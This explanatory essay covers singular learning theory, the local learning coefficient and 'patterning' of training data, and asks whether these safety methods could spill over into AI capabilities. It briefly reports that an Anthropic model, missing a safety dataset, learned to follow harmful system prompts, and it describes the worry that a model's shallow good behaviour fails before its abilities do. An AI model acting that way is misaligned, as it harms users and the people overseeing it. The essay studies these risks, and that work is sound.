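# Developmental interpretability and singular learning theory as possible tools for steering AI training

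## What the methods measure, and what is meant by spillover

Developmental interpretability studies a neural network's internal structure by tracking how it changes during training. It compares checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points in training, to find out when a given piece of machinery appeared and what caused it. Most other interpretability research examines how a finished model computes its answers. Much of the mathematics of developmental interpretability comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed over more than two decades. The researchers who proposed developmental interpretability in 2023 were motivated by safety and hoped to catch dangerous capabilities while they were still forming. But a reliable account of when and why a network learns something would interest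 anyone who trains networks.

### The loss landscape and degeneracy

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the network does at a given setting of the weights. For a language model, it is low when the model gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. The loss landscape is a picture in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height of the ground there. Training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly estimates the downhill direction from a small batch of data and takes a short step that way. Training ends at one location, usually one where the loss is low.

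Classical statistics mostly deals with bowl-shaped loss landscapes. In ordinary linear regression, there is a single best setting of the weights, and any step away from it raises the loss. Neural networks are different. A ReLU neuron, a common type, passes positive signals through and blocks negative ones. If its incoming weights are multiplied by a positive number, say two, and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number, the network still computes exactly the same function, so the loss stays level along a whole curve of settings. This freedom to vary the weights without changing what the network does is called degeneracy, and a model that has it is called singular, which gives the theory its name.

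The doubling-and-halving trick works almost everywhere in a network, so researchers learn very little from it. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician most responsible for bringing SLT into AI safety, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the degeneracies worth studying are those that differ between solutions, because they reflect different ways of modelling the data. For example, the weights attached to an input can change without affecting the output if the network has learned to ignore that input, but not if the network uses it.

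### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) puts a number on this slack. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Start at a minimum of the loss and pick a small tolerance ε. Collect all the nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and near the minimum it follows a power law (in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor):

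V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC.

Two loss landscapes with a single weight w illustrate this. If L = w², the loss stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. This valley has width 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If L = w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the w² valley is 0.02 wide and the w⁴ valley is 0.2 wide. Dividing the tolerance by sixteen narrows the w² valley by a factor of four, but the w⁴ valley by only a factor of two. A lower LLC therefore means a less tightly constrained solution, with more ways to vary the weights without raising the loss much.

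The LLC measures how quickly a valley narrows as the tolerance falls, which is easy to confuse with how steep the valley is. L = 100w² makes a much narrower valley than L = w², but lowering the tolerance narrows both by the same proportion, so both have an LLC of 1/2.

In a bowl-shaped landscape, each weight contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so a model with d weights has an LLC of d/2. In his conversation with Filan, Murfet gives an example with ten weights whose loss is a sum of only eight squares. Two directions don't affect the loss, so the LLC is 4 rather than 5. In a neural network the LLC can fall far below half the number of weights, which is why Lau and colleagues propose it as a measure of complexity where counting weights would mislead. They also interpret the LLC, written λ, in terms of information. Each time the tolerance halves, it takes roughly λ more bits to specify a setting of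 the weights that meets it.

The LLC depends on the data as well as the weights, because the loss does, so the same weights can have a different LLC under a different mix of training data. Its definition also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, and a network's weights are rarely at one halfway through training. In practice, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights close to the current ones with a noisy form of gradient descent (SGLD), adding a term that keeps the samples from drifting away. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume, partly to avoid needing this term.

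### The posterior and the free energy formula

Bayesian statistics starts with a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and, as data arrive, moves probability towards the settings that predicted the data well. The distribution after n data points is the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and developers do not train their models by Bayesian updating. SLT is still a theory about the posterior, and its central result concerns how the posterior's probability is divided between regions of the landscape.

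A region can hold a large share of the probability because its loss is low, or because it contains a great many settings that are nearly as good as its best one. Watanabe's free energy formula combines the two:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the region's minimum, λ is the LLC there, and log is the natural logarithm. A region's probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy F is the most probable. The second term follows from the volume law. With n data points, settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have almost no probability. The volume of settings with loss within about 1/n of the minimum is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ log n.

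The nL term grows in proportion to the amount of data, n, while the log n term grows much more slowly. A loosely constrained solution (one with a low LLC) can therefore have the lower free energy despite a worse loss when there is little data, but not when there is enough. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.51 and an LLC of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 15. A has the lower free energy until about n = 4,170, where 0.01n = 5 log n and the two are equal.

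| Data points (n) | F of solution A | F of solution B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579.1 | 603.6 | about 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 2,122.9 | 2,124.4 | about 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 2,210.1 | 2,210.0 | roughly even |
| 4,500 | 2,379.1 | 2,376.2 | about 19 to 1 for B |
| 10,000 | 5,192.1 | 5,138.2 | overwhelmingly for B |

Most of the posterior probability moves from A to B over a few hundred data points around 4,170, even though the amount of data grows smoothly and each solution's loss and LLC stay the same throughout the table. If A and B had the same loss, the one with the lower LLC would have the higher posterior probability at every sample size, so there would be no crossover.

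The formula is an approximation for large n. It leaves out smaller terms, including constants that depend on the region, and at a few hundred data points these terms can shift a crossover or remove it. Researchers have to check by experiment whether the formula holds well enough in a given system.

### Two kinds of phase transition

The change from A to B is a phase transition of the posterior, which is a distribution over all possible weights. As the dataset grows past some critical size, most of the probability moves from one kind of solution to another. "Phase transition" can also mean a change in a single network over the course of its training steps. The network stays near one kind of solution for a while, often with the loss on a plateau, and then moves fairly quickly to another.

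Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied both in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six inputs into two internal dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the relevant solutions the arrows in use point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon uses all six inputs and has a lower loss of 0.048, but it constrains three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to the LLC, bringing it to 8.5. The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes and found the switch between 600 and 700.

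They then trained the same network with SGD. The training paths showed plateaus at the same family of polygons, and each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC, as one would expect if SGD, like the posterior, accepts a higher LLC in exchange for a lower loss. But none of the runs they observed went from the pentagon to the hexagon, which was the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues point out that a transition in the posterior need not appear in training, for instance when the two solutions lie far apart or a high ridge separates them. They propose a weaker link, that each transition in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

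In larger networks the link is a conjecture. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD is not rigorously justified, and that it was unclear whether the predictions about phases applied to very large models. Researchers can use the LLC without resolving this, by measuring it during training and checking whether it changes when something else of interest does. Experiments then have to show whether the measure the theory supplies is useful.

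Outside SLT the term is used even more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, applies it to any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internals, abrupt or not. Its standard example is the formation of induction heads, components of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it the last time. In the models examined in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Catherine Olsson and colleagues, 2022), these heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The models' use of earlier context improved sharply in the same window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. The survey also reports controlled experiments in which many heads changed gradually and only their combined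 effect looked abrupt, so a steep curve does not prove that something changed suddenly inside the network.

### From describing a model to choosing its data

The LLC describes the solution a network has reached. A susceptibility describes how that solution would respond to different data. It is the rate at which some property of the model, averaged over the posterior, changes when a particular piece of training data gets slightly more weight. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that uses this relation in reverse. The researcher chooses a change in the model and computes the reweighting of the training data that should produce it.

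Patterning depends more on the conjecture about SGD than measurement does. Its calculation is about the posterior, but SGD then trains the model on the reweighted data. Wang and Murfet state that the correspondence between the posterior and SGD is a hypothesis, and they offer their experiments as further evidence for it.

### Who does the work

For most of its history, SLT had a small following. Murfet and his colleague Susan Wei began looking at it at the University of Melbourne around 2020, at first as a possible theory of deep learning. Murfet told Filan that the subject was extremely niche at the time, and that he had been pessimistic about anyone ever estimating the LLC in a network with a hundred million weights.

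The connection to AI safety took shape in 2023. In the middle of the year, Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and two co-authors proposed developmental interpretability, a research agenda organised around phase transitions. In October, several of them launched Timaeus, a research organisation, to work on the agenda and on SLT more broadly. Murfet later gave up a tenured post to direct its research. Wang and Furman, who co-wrote the work above, were also at Timaeus.

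Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported on 15 June that researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had formed a nonprofit named Sequent. Two weeks after its launch, the organisation changed its name to Resolution because a formal-verification startup was also called Sequent. Resolution works on SLT alongside other approaches, including game theory and scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In its founding statement, it planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving soon committed $108 million outright and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Timaeus had started less than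 three years earlier with grants of about $142,000.

### Spillover, and three uses of a measurement

Spillover is the use of safety research to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. It can happen without bad faith and without the involvement of the researchers who did the original work. Resolution plans to spend its computing budget on small and medium-sized experiments and rules out large training runs, so its work would spill over into the most capable models only if an AI company tried a published method and found it worth using.

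Patterning might serve both purposes. In one of Wang and Murfet's experiments, giving certain tokens more weight made a circuit form earlier in a small language model, and giving them less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it. A safety team could use the same calculation to hold back a capability it considered dangerous as a product team could use to develop a capability it wanted. This overlap also seems implicit in Resolution's founding statement, which describes learning theory as a possible source of "knobs" for training, meaning knowledge of when to intervene, while other research would have to determine what behaviour to aim for. Resolution's stated default is to publish openly and fast, "subject to dual-use review".

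How much a company could gain from a measurement depends on whether it can use the measurement to monitor a training run, predict how the run will go, or change it.

Watching a run means taking the measurement at successive checkpoints and working out what happened. Lau and colleagues did this with an image classifier, which they trained at several learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values (settings that govern the size and noisiness of each training step). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were associated with a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. Researchers can do this kind of watching entirely from saved checkpoints after training is over, and they need only a measurement that tracks something real.

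Prediction is a harder test because the forecaster has to make a claim about a later stage of the run, or about a bigger run, before seeing it. It is also worth more money, because a developer who knows early that a run will disappoint can stop paying for it. Developers already use scaling laws for this. These are fitted formulas that predict overall loss from model size, data and compute, but they don't predict individual abilities that appear suddenly.

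Changing a training run means altering its data, settings or network design so that the model learns something different, or learns the same thing sooner. To do this, the developer needs to know how these choices affect what the model learns and when. A measurement might track the growth of a circuit perfectly without showing how to speed it up.

According to Barez and colleagues, most of the evidence for the LLC so far comes from researchers matching changes in it to events they already knew about, after training had ended. Nobody had yet used it to predict a transition in advance. The survey also describes a full cycle in which a developer sets an acceptable range for some quantity, monitors it during training, intervenes when the run leaves that range, and then tests the result. Published work includes individual steps, but Barez and colleagues found no system that performs the whole cycle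 at scale. A developer can, however, change a run without monitoring it. Wang and Murfet choose the new data weights before training begins, using measurements from a model they have already trained.

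## The case that these methods will become training tools

Research on how neural networks learn has twice become a routine part of training large models. Scaling laws began as a regularity in measurements, and muP began as a theory of very wide networks. Developers now use both to make choices before an expensive run. People who expect the LLC and susceptibilities to follow the same path can cite these precedents, which also show what trainers needed from a method before they adopted it.

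### Scaling laws

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must divide it between a bigger model and more training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The fitted curves gave a rule for dividing the compute, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, where C is compute, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of data. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as much data. The rule encouraged developers to build very large models such as GPT-3.

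Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found a different rule by training more than 400 models. According to a replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), one of their methods was to train models of several sizes on a fixed compute budget to find the best size for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion and trained on four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. Because it was smaller, it also took less compute to run.

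Kaplan's rule had therefore pushed developers towards models that were too large for their data. Using the rule was still reasonable, since they had to divide their compute between model size and data somehow. They used the power laws before anyone had explained them or even found the right exponents.

### muP

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Developers usually find good values by trial and error, but they can typically train a frontier model only once at full scale (*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, 2026). Tuning a small model and copying its settings to the large one often fails when the networks are set up in the standard way. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer and found that the best learning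 rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten.

In a toy network, a single number x enters n hidden units through weights U and leaves through weights V, so the output is VᵀUx. After one step of gradient descent, the output contains a term θUᵀUx, where θ does not grow with n. UᵀU is a sum of n squares, each about 1 on average, so the effect of the step grows in proportion to the width. A learning rate that suits a narrow network is therefore far too high for a wide one. muP divides the learning rate of V by n, which turns the term into θUᵀUx/n and keeps it about the same size at any width. It also adjusts the learning rate of U and the starting size of V to match. Similar rules for each layer of a larger network keep the best settings for a small model close to the best settings for a big one.

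Yang and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They tuned the hyperparameters by random search on a proxy, a much smaller model with about 40 million weights, then used them for the large model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a re-run with the original GPT-3 settings, and its test results were comparable to those of the published 13-billion-weight GPT-3. The comparison with the re-run is confounded because the re-run used a different attention mechanism by mistake, and numerical problems led the team to train the muP model at higher precision. The team also tested BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million weights, against a well-tuned baseline. Settings from a 13-million-weight proxy lowered its test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, while copying settings without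 muP made training diverge.

Yang and colleagues call *Tensor Programs V* the first major practical benefit of the theory in the series' earlier papers. Trainers had found little use for that theory before then, so the fact that they have found little use for SLT so far isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

Methods of this kind are now common. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Falcon and Cohere among the developers that have used variants of muP, and reports signs of it in the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes MetaP, an in-house technique whose hyperparameters transferred well across width, depth, batch size and amount of training data. Hugging Face, which distributes the models, thinks muP probably inspired MetaP.

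The South Korean company Kakao used muP to carry the learning rate from small models to large ones when it trained a model with 155 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active for any one token (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Let's Scale Step by Step*). Kakao then fitted a line to short runs to estimate the best rate for a run of 10 trillion tokens. The five proxy runs together took about 1% as much compute as the final run.

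The evidence for the theory behind muP is weaker than the evidence that muP works in practice. Kosson and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, is mainly responsible for keeping the best learning rate stable across model sizes. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), a single change to the standard set-up makes hyperparameters transfer about as well as they do under muP.

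Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared muP with plain curve fitting. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights and fitted a formula for the best learning rate, which falls by about 14% when the model doubles in size and about 22% when the data doubles. They then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion weights with each method. The models that used the formula did better than the muP models on two tests of general knowledge.

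Developers adopted muP even though its theory now looks wrong in important respects, so they could also use SLT without proof that its results about the posterior apply to SGD. But they may find that a simple fitted formula does the same job better.

### Four conditions for a training tool

The two histories suggest that a measurement must meet four conditions to become a training tool. These conditions are our own interpretation, and none of the papers above proposes them.

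1. It informs a decision that trainers must make. Nobody can train a model without choosing its size and a learning rate.
2. It is affordable. Tuning cost 7% as much as pretraining in the GPT-3 example and about 1% as much at Kakao.
3. It carries over to larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to models of up to about 16 billion weights and used it to design one of 70 billion.
4. It beats existing practice. muP replaced a kind of copying that could make training diverge, though the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may since have lost its lead.

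Yang and colleagues discuss the puzzle of why hyperparameters tuned on a small model carry over to a large one. The best hyperparameters have to stop changing while the model is still small, but the model's abilities have to keep changing as it grows, or there would be no point in training the large one. They could not explain why hyperparameters behave this way, or predict what else would. Susceptibilities describe a model's internal structure, some of which presumably changes with size. Only experiments can show whether data weights calculated on a small model still work on a large one.

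### The argument from neutrality

Another reason to expect spillover is that the patterning calculation is the same whatever the purpose of the change. In Wang and Murfet's language-model experiment, reversing the sign of the target turned a method for growing a circuit built around induction heads into a method for suppressing it. When they made the circuit form sooner, they were already speeding up the development of a capability, though in a tiny model.

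Hoogland (2025), a co-founder of Timaeus, said in a September talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, that "alignment techniques are capability techniques". He argued that every practical method for aligning a model is an existing deep learning method with different data.

| Method | Data used to build capability | Data used for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Internet text | Demonstrations of helpful or harmful behaviour |
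| Reinforcement learning | Maths and coding answers that a program can check | Preferences between pairs of responses |
| Training on data that the model has modified itself | Maths and coding problems | A written set of moral principles |

Hoogland told an audience member that he considered data more important than compute or memory because the same architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. If he is right, a science of which data produces which behaviour would be useful for training in general.

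But developers may not find the two uses equally attractive. A developer who wants a higher benchmark score can already select data by its effect on that score. Wang and Murfet contrast this kind of data curation with patterning, which targets the model's internal structure. To improve performance with patterning, a developer would first have to know which structures help.

Patterning has more to offer where test scores are misleading. Wang and Murfet studied a bracket-matching task in which models with perfect training accuracy had learned different rules and gave different answers on new kinds of input. A company whose model passes every internal test and then fails with customers has much the same problem as a safety team worried that its model only appears well behaved.

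### The steam engine comparison

In the same talk, Hoogland compared AI today with the steam engine in the early nineteenth century. Engineers had made engines more efficient by tinkering, without understanding them deeply. In 1817 a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people, and Parliament set up a committee to investigate. The committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. In Hoogland's account, it also asked for long-term research, because higher pressures and temperatures made engines more efficient and the engines were too valuable to give up.

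Hoogland credits thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases with explaining trends in efficiency, and catastrophe theory and the study of critical phenomena with explaining why machines suddenly rupture. He concludes that engineers needed theory both to advance the technology and to make it safe. But physicists had worked out the main laws of thermodynamics by the 1850s, while catastrophe theory dates from the 1960s. If learning theory developed in the same order, it would improve performance long before it explained dangerous failures.

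### What cost would the methods reduce?

Scaling laws and muP reduced costs that every large training run already faced, much as thermodynamics helped engine owners reduce what they were already spending on coal. The closest equivalent that developmental interpretability could reduce is the cost of choosing training data.

Meta's account of Llama 4 illustrates how much data selection developers do. The pretraining mixture contained more than 30 trillion tokens. For fine-tuning on example responses, Meta used its own models to identify easy examples and discarded more than half of the data, and 95% for Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Researchers have also used small models to choose data for large ones. *αTransfer* (2026) cites DoReMi, a method that uses a model with 280 million weights to set the data mixture for one with 8 billion.

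Susceptibilities could fit into this work. Answering another audience question, Hoogland explained that one type of susceptibility generalises influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a model. He said his team believed its version achieved state-of-the-art results at predicting what happens when a model is retrained on altered data. A developer choosing data to improve performance would want this prediction. The claim was the team's own, made before it had released the papers, and other methods already existed for the task.

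Trainers could also waste less compute on failed runs if a measurement revealed trouble before the loss curve did. But they would have to take this measurement repeatedly on the large model itself, whereas they use scaling laws and muP on small models before the main run. The signal may also be hard to read. Murfet said in *Embryology of AI*, an interview with him and Hoogland on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that nobody really expects hundreds of clear step changes in measurements of a large model. Researchers would need more finely tuned instruments to find the structure in what looks like a fairly uniform process.

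Training can also go smoothly and still teach a model the wrong behaviour. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, gave an example from the training of Claude 4. Anthropic accidentally left out a safety dataset about harmful system prompts (system prompts are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and the model learned to follow harmful prompts when it should have refused. Anthropic discovered the problem through behavioural tests and patched it. Labenz hoped measurements during training could catch such mistakes earlier.

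Meta had a comparable problem with performance. It found that fine-tuning on example responses and preferences could constrain a model too much, leaving it less able to explore during later reinforcement learning and worse at reasoning, coding and maths. It then removed the easy examples and made the fine-tuning lighter. Both companies discovered how their data affected their models by training on it and examining the result. If they had been able to calculate these effects reliably beforehand, they would not have needed to fix them afterwards.

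## The proponents' case for doing the research anyway

The developers of these methods have acknowledged since 2023 that their work could speed up AI progress. Their main defence is that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, probably needs a deep theory of learning, while making systems more capable has so far needed very little theory. They have said much less about how they decide which results are safe to publish.

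### What Timaeus promised in 2023

In its October 2023 launch post, Timaeus acknowledged that fundamental progress in SLT or developmental interpretability could further accelerate AI capabilities in the medium term. It was asking other alignment researchers and organisations for advice, and it promised to have "institutional forms" in place to help it handle the risk by the end of the research sprint then under way. Timaeus didn't explain what these would be, but the term could cover an outside reviewer or a rule for withholding results.

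One reader worried that interpretability could help people build dangerously powerful systems long before anyone understood how to direct them, and asked whether Timaeus would consider not publishing by default. Timaeus replied that it already didn't publish by default but decided project by project, and that it judged its current projects to carry no significant risk of advancing capabilities. Another reader favoured a strong presumption towards publishing this sort of research.

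Timaeus also saw a risk in recruiting scientists to work on alignment, since they might advance capabilities too. It answered that scientists were starting to think about AI risk anyway, so the question was when they would contribute and what they would work on. But if the worry is that AI will advance too fast, bringing a discovery forward by several years could do harm even if someone would have made it eventually.

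The group had at least planned to study the risk. Its 2023 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors pay for research projects, listed "a confidential capability risk assessment of DevInterp" among the work to be done.

In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) described its papers, a software package that lets anyone use its techniques, and talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. It didn't mention the institutional forms, the risk assessment or capabilities risk in general. In its review of the following year, Timaeus (2025) again didn't mention any of these, or its publication policy. It did name outreach to "scaling labs", the companies that build the largest models, as one of the two ways it pursued its mission. Wang and Murfet also don't comment on dual use in the abstract or plain-language summary of their patterning paper, where they present speeding up a structure's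 formation alongside delaying it, though such summaries rarely discuss risk.

Outsiders can't learn from these reports who, if anyone, assessed the risk, what they concluded, or whether Timaeus ever held back a result. The group may have assessed the risk confidentially, or had internal rules that it saw no reason to describe.

### Murfet's argument

Murfet, the mathematician who established Timaeus's research agenda, gave a much fuller defence in his interview with Filan in May 2024, seven months after the launch. He began by stressing how uncertain he was. He said that theory is harder to assess than experiment because a single theoretical advance can suddenly make sense of many results, and that his answer might look extremely foolish within six months. He had discussed the question at length with the founders of Timaeus and with researchers elsewhere, and they had favoured directions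 that seemed to help alignment enough to justify the risk. But he admitted that he still had no very systematic way to compare the benefit with the risk.

Murfet's argument depends on what further progress in capabilities would require. If it requires nothing deep, developers will reach dangerous systems by continuing roughly as they are, with or without SLT. Murfet wasn't very concerned about SLT research in this case, although he thought researchers should still avoid work that seemed unusually likely to help capabilities.

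Progress could also stall because people use some kind of reasoning that current models can't easily represent. Overcoming this would take an insight into architecture, training or data. That insight might come from a better theory of how learning machines work and how structure in the data becomes structure in the model. Engineers could work backwards from the theory to design better architectures. Murfet considered this the main way SLT could do harm.

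He then asked whether alignment needs theory. Developers had made their systems more capable with essentially no theory, he said, because deep learning was in some sense easy to get working, but alignment did not seem to have benefited greatly from experiments. He acknowledged that the big AI companies believed in the experimental approach and that he didn't know they were wrong. But if alignment was a different kind of problem, their success with capabilities was poor evidence that they would succeed with alignment.

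Murfet thought it might be different because of an argument from Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk. Some patterns in training data, such as the rules of arithmetic, explain many things in the world, and a model may learn these more deeply than the patterns its developers add to make it behave well. In unfamiliar situations, the shallower patterns may break first, damaging the model's good behaviour but leaving its abilities intact. To prevent this, researchers would need to tell deep patterns from shallow ones. Murfet thought SLT could eventually provide measurements for this, but he called that a motivating story without much support so far.

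He concluded that the research should go ahead unless someone had a very strong argument that it was dangerous. He said it would be extremely embarrassing to face catastrophe and then discover that a fairly small number of people could have averted it by thinking hard for a few years. If capabilities reached a plateau and theory seemed likely to help end the plateau, he and his colleagues would have to reassess. He would also value theoretical work less if companies made significant progress on the core problems of alignment by experiment while capabilities were stuck.

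Filan restated the argument as four cases, depending on whether a lack of theory is holding back alignment, capabilities, both or neither.

| | Capabilities need new theory | Capabilities don't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | Compare how much the research would speed up each | Do the research |
| **Alignment doesn't need new theory** | Avoid the research | Compare how much the research would speed up each |

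Murfet agreed with this summary, and he thought the evidence put the world in the top right cell. Filan pointed out that some researchers are optimistic about existing alignment methods because they think the data already contains what alignment requires and developers only need a way to use it. If they are right, the world is in the bottom right cell, and the case for SLT depends on the comparison that Murfet had no systematic way to make.

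### Savings that don't need a plateau

Murfet worried mainly that SLT would supply a missing insight and restart stalled progress in capabilities, and worried least about the case where capabilities were already advancing smoothly. A method derived from SLT could still spill over in that case by making training less expensive, as muP did for models that developers could already train.

In that case, developers might reach dangerous capabilities anyway, but a compute saving would let them get there sooner. Suppose a developer's computing budget doubles every year, nothing else limits its progress, and a new method cuts the compute needed for each result by 10%. The developer will then reach each result about eight weeks earlier, or about four weeks earlier if the budget quadruples every year. A method that halved the compute would bring results forward by a year in the first case and six months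 in the second.

These percentages are invented for illustration, and nobody has shown that SLT would save any compute. They suggest that one modest saving would matter little, which supports Murfet's conclusion. But savings add up, and five separate methods that each saved 10% would bring results forward by about nine months if the budget doubled every year. Murfet's case for trying also assumes that researchers will have several years to think, so he can't treat lost time as unimportant just because developers would eventually reach the same results.

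Murfet's emphasis on architecture has also dated. Timaeus was still developing susceptibilities when it reviewed 2024, and the patterning paper appeared in 2026. Both concern training data, which a developer has to choose for every run. Murfet did mention that a missing insight might be about data, but a developer could benefit from patterning without a new insight if the calculation chose data better than its existing methods.

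The measurements that Murfet wanted for alignment could also have commercial uses. If researchers could tell which patterns a model had learned deeply, they might predict which safety training would survive further training or a change of circumstances. A product team could predict in the same way which skills its next round of fine-tuning would damage, a problem Meta had with Llama 4.

The top right cell of Filan's table therefore needs a qualification. Theory could be essential for alignment and unnecessary for capabilities, yet still reduce the resources needed to advance capabilities. Doing the research might well still be the right decision, but someone would have to estimate that reduction and compare it with the expected benefit to alignment.

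### Has progress reached a plateau?

Murfet didn't say how he would recognise a plateau, but one relevant measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, reported that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year.

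Epoch AI fitted the faster trend to 13 reasoning models, each of which had the highest score of any reasoning model when it came out. They range from OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6, to the most recent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. That is slightly above the fitted line, which gives 162.0 for that date. By this measure, Murfet's condition for a reassessment hasn't been met.

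The index can't rule out the obstacle he described, because models could keep improving on benchmarks while still lacking a kind of reasoning that the benchmarks don't test. Progress sped up in 2024 because of a new way of training models, so scaling up the old methods might not have kept progress this fast. The index also doesn't show how developers found the new method. Finding it by experiment, as they found most of their earlier ones, would support Murfet's claim that capabilities need little theory, while needing a theoretical insight to find it would count against that claim.

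Another drawback of waiting for a plateau before reassessing is that researchers can't take back what they have published. By February 2024, anyone could download Timaeus's software. If progress stalled in 2028, companies looking for a way forward could read every SLT paper published up to then, and the researchers could withhold only later work. A result that seems harmless while capabilities are advancing without theory might matter once they stall. Researchers who took Murfet's argument seriously would have to consider this possibility before releasing each result.

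### The position in 2026

Timaeus said in 2023 that it didn't publish by default, but Resolution, the larger organisation that Murfet and Hoogland helped to found in 2026, publishes openly by default, subject to its dual-use review. It says openness makes collaboration with other organisations more fruitful, and it hopes to share its tools for automating research where it can. Resolution also wants to be free to warn people loudly if it finds only obstacles to alignment, and a warning would carry more weight if others could check the published evidence.

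The change may be smaller than it looks, because a strict review could stop the same papers that a cautious project-by-project policy would have stopped. But Resolution didn't explain in its launch post who carries out the review, what standard they apply, or what happens to a result that fails. It didn't mention the review at all when it announced its grant. The review is the closest thing in these public statements to the institutional forms that Timaeus promised, but so far Resolution has described it in only three words.

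The review would matter most for the work on SLT. Resolution hopes this work will find the "knobs" of training, while research on scalable oversight helps people decide how to set them. The knobs would be useful for any purpose, and most of what is specific to alignment comes from elsewhere, so a company that read only the SLT papers could choose its own settings.

Resolution also wants AI companies to use its work. It argues that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier, and it hopes to improve alignment there in the near term, for example by changing post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Success would also make spillover easier, because the developers of the most capable models would be using Resolution's methods and would have the expertise and software to try using them to improve ordinary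 performance.

Some proponents have written about better training as a goal in its own right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which Hoogland and Murfet co-authored with many others, is an agenda for research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. One section covers using such research to improve training and inference (running a finished model).

### Automating the research

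Resolution's use of AI to do research creates a separate risk. It plans to invest heavily in automating alignment research because it believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. In 2026 it set up a team for agent foundations, which seeks new theory for understanding minds. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, team member Jeremy Gillen wrote that while deciding whether to join, he had worried that the focus on automation might lead Resolution to contribute to AI capabilities research, and so possibly shorten the time left before superintelligence.

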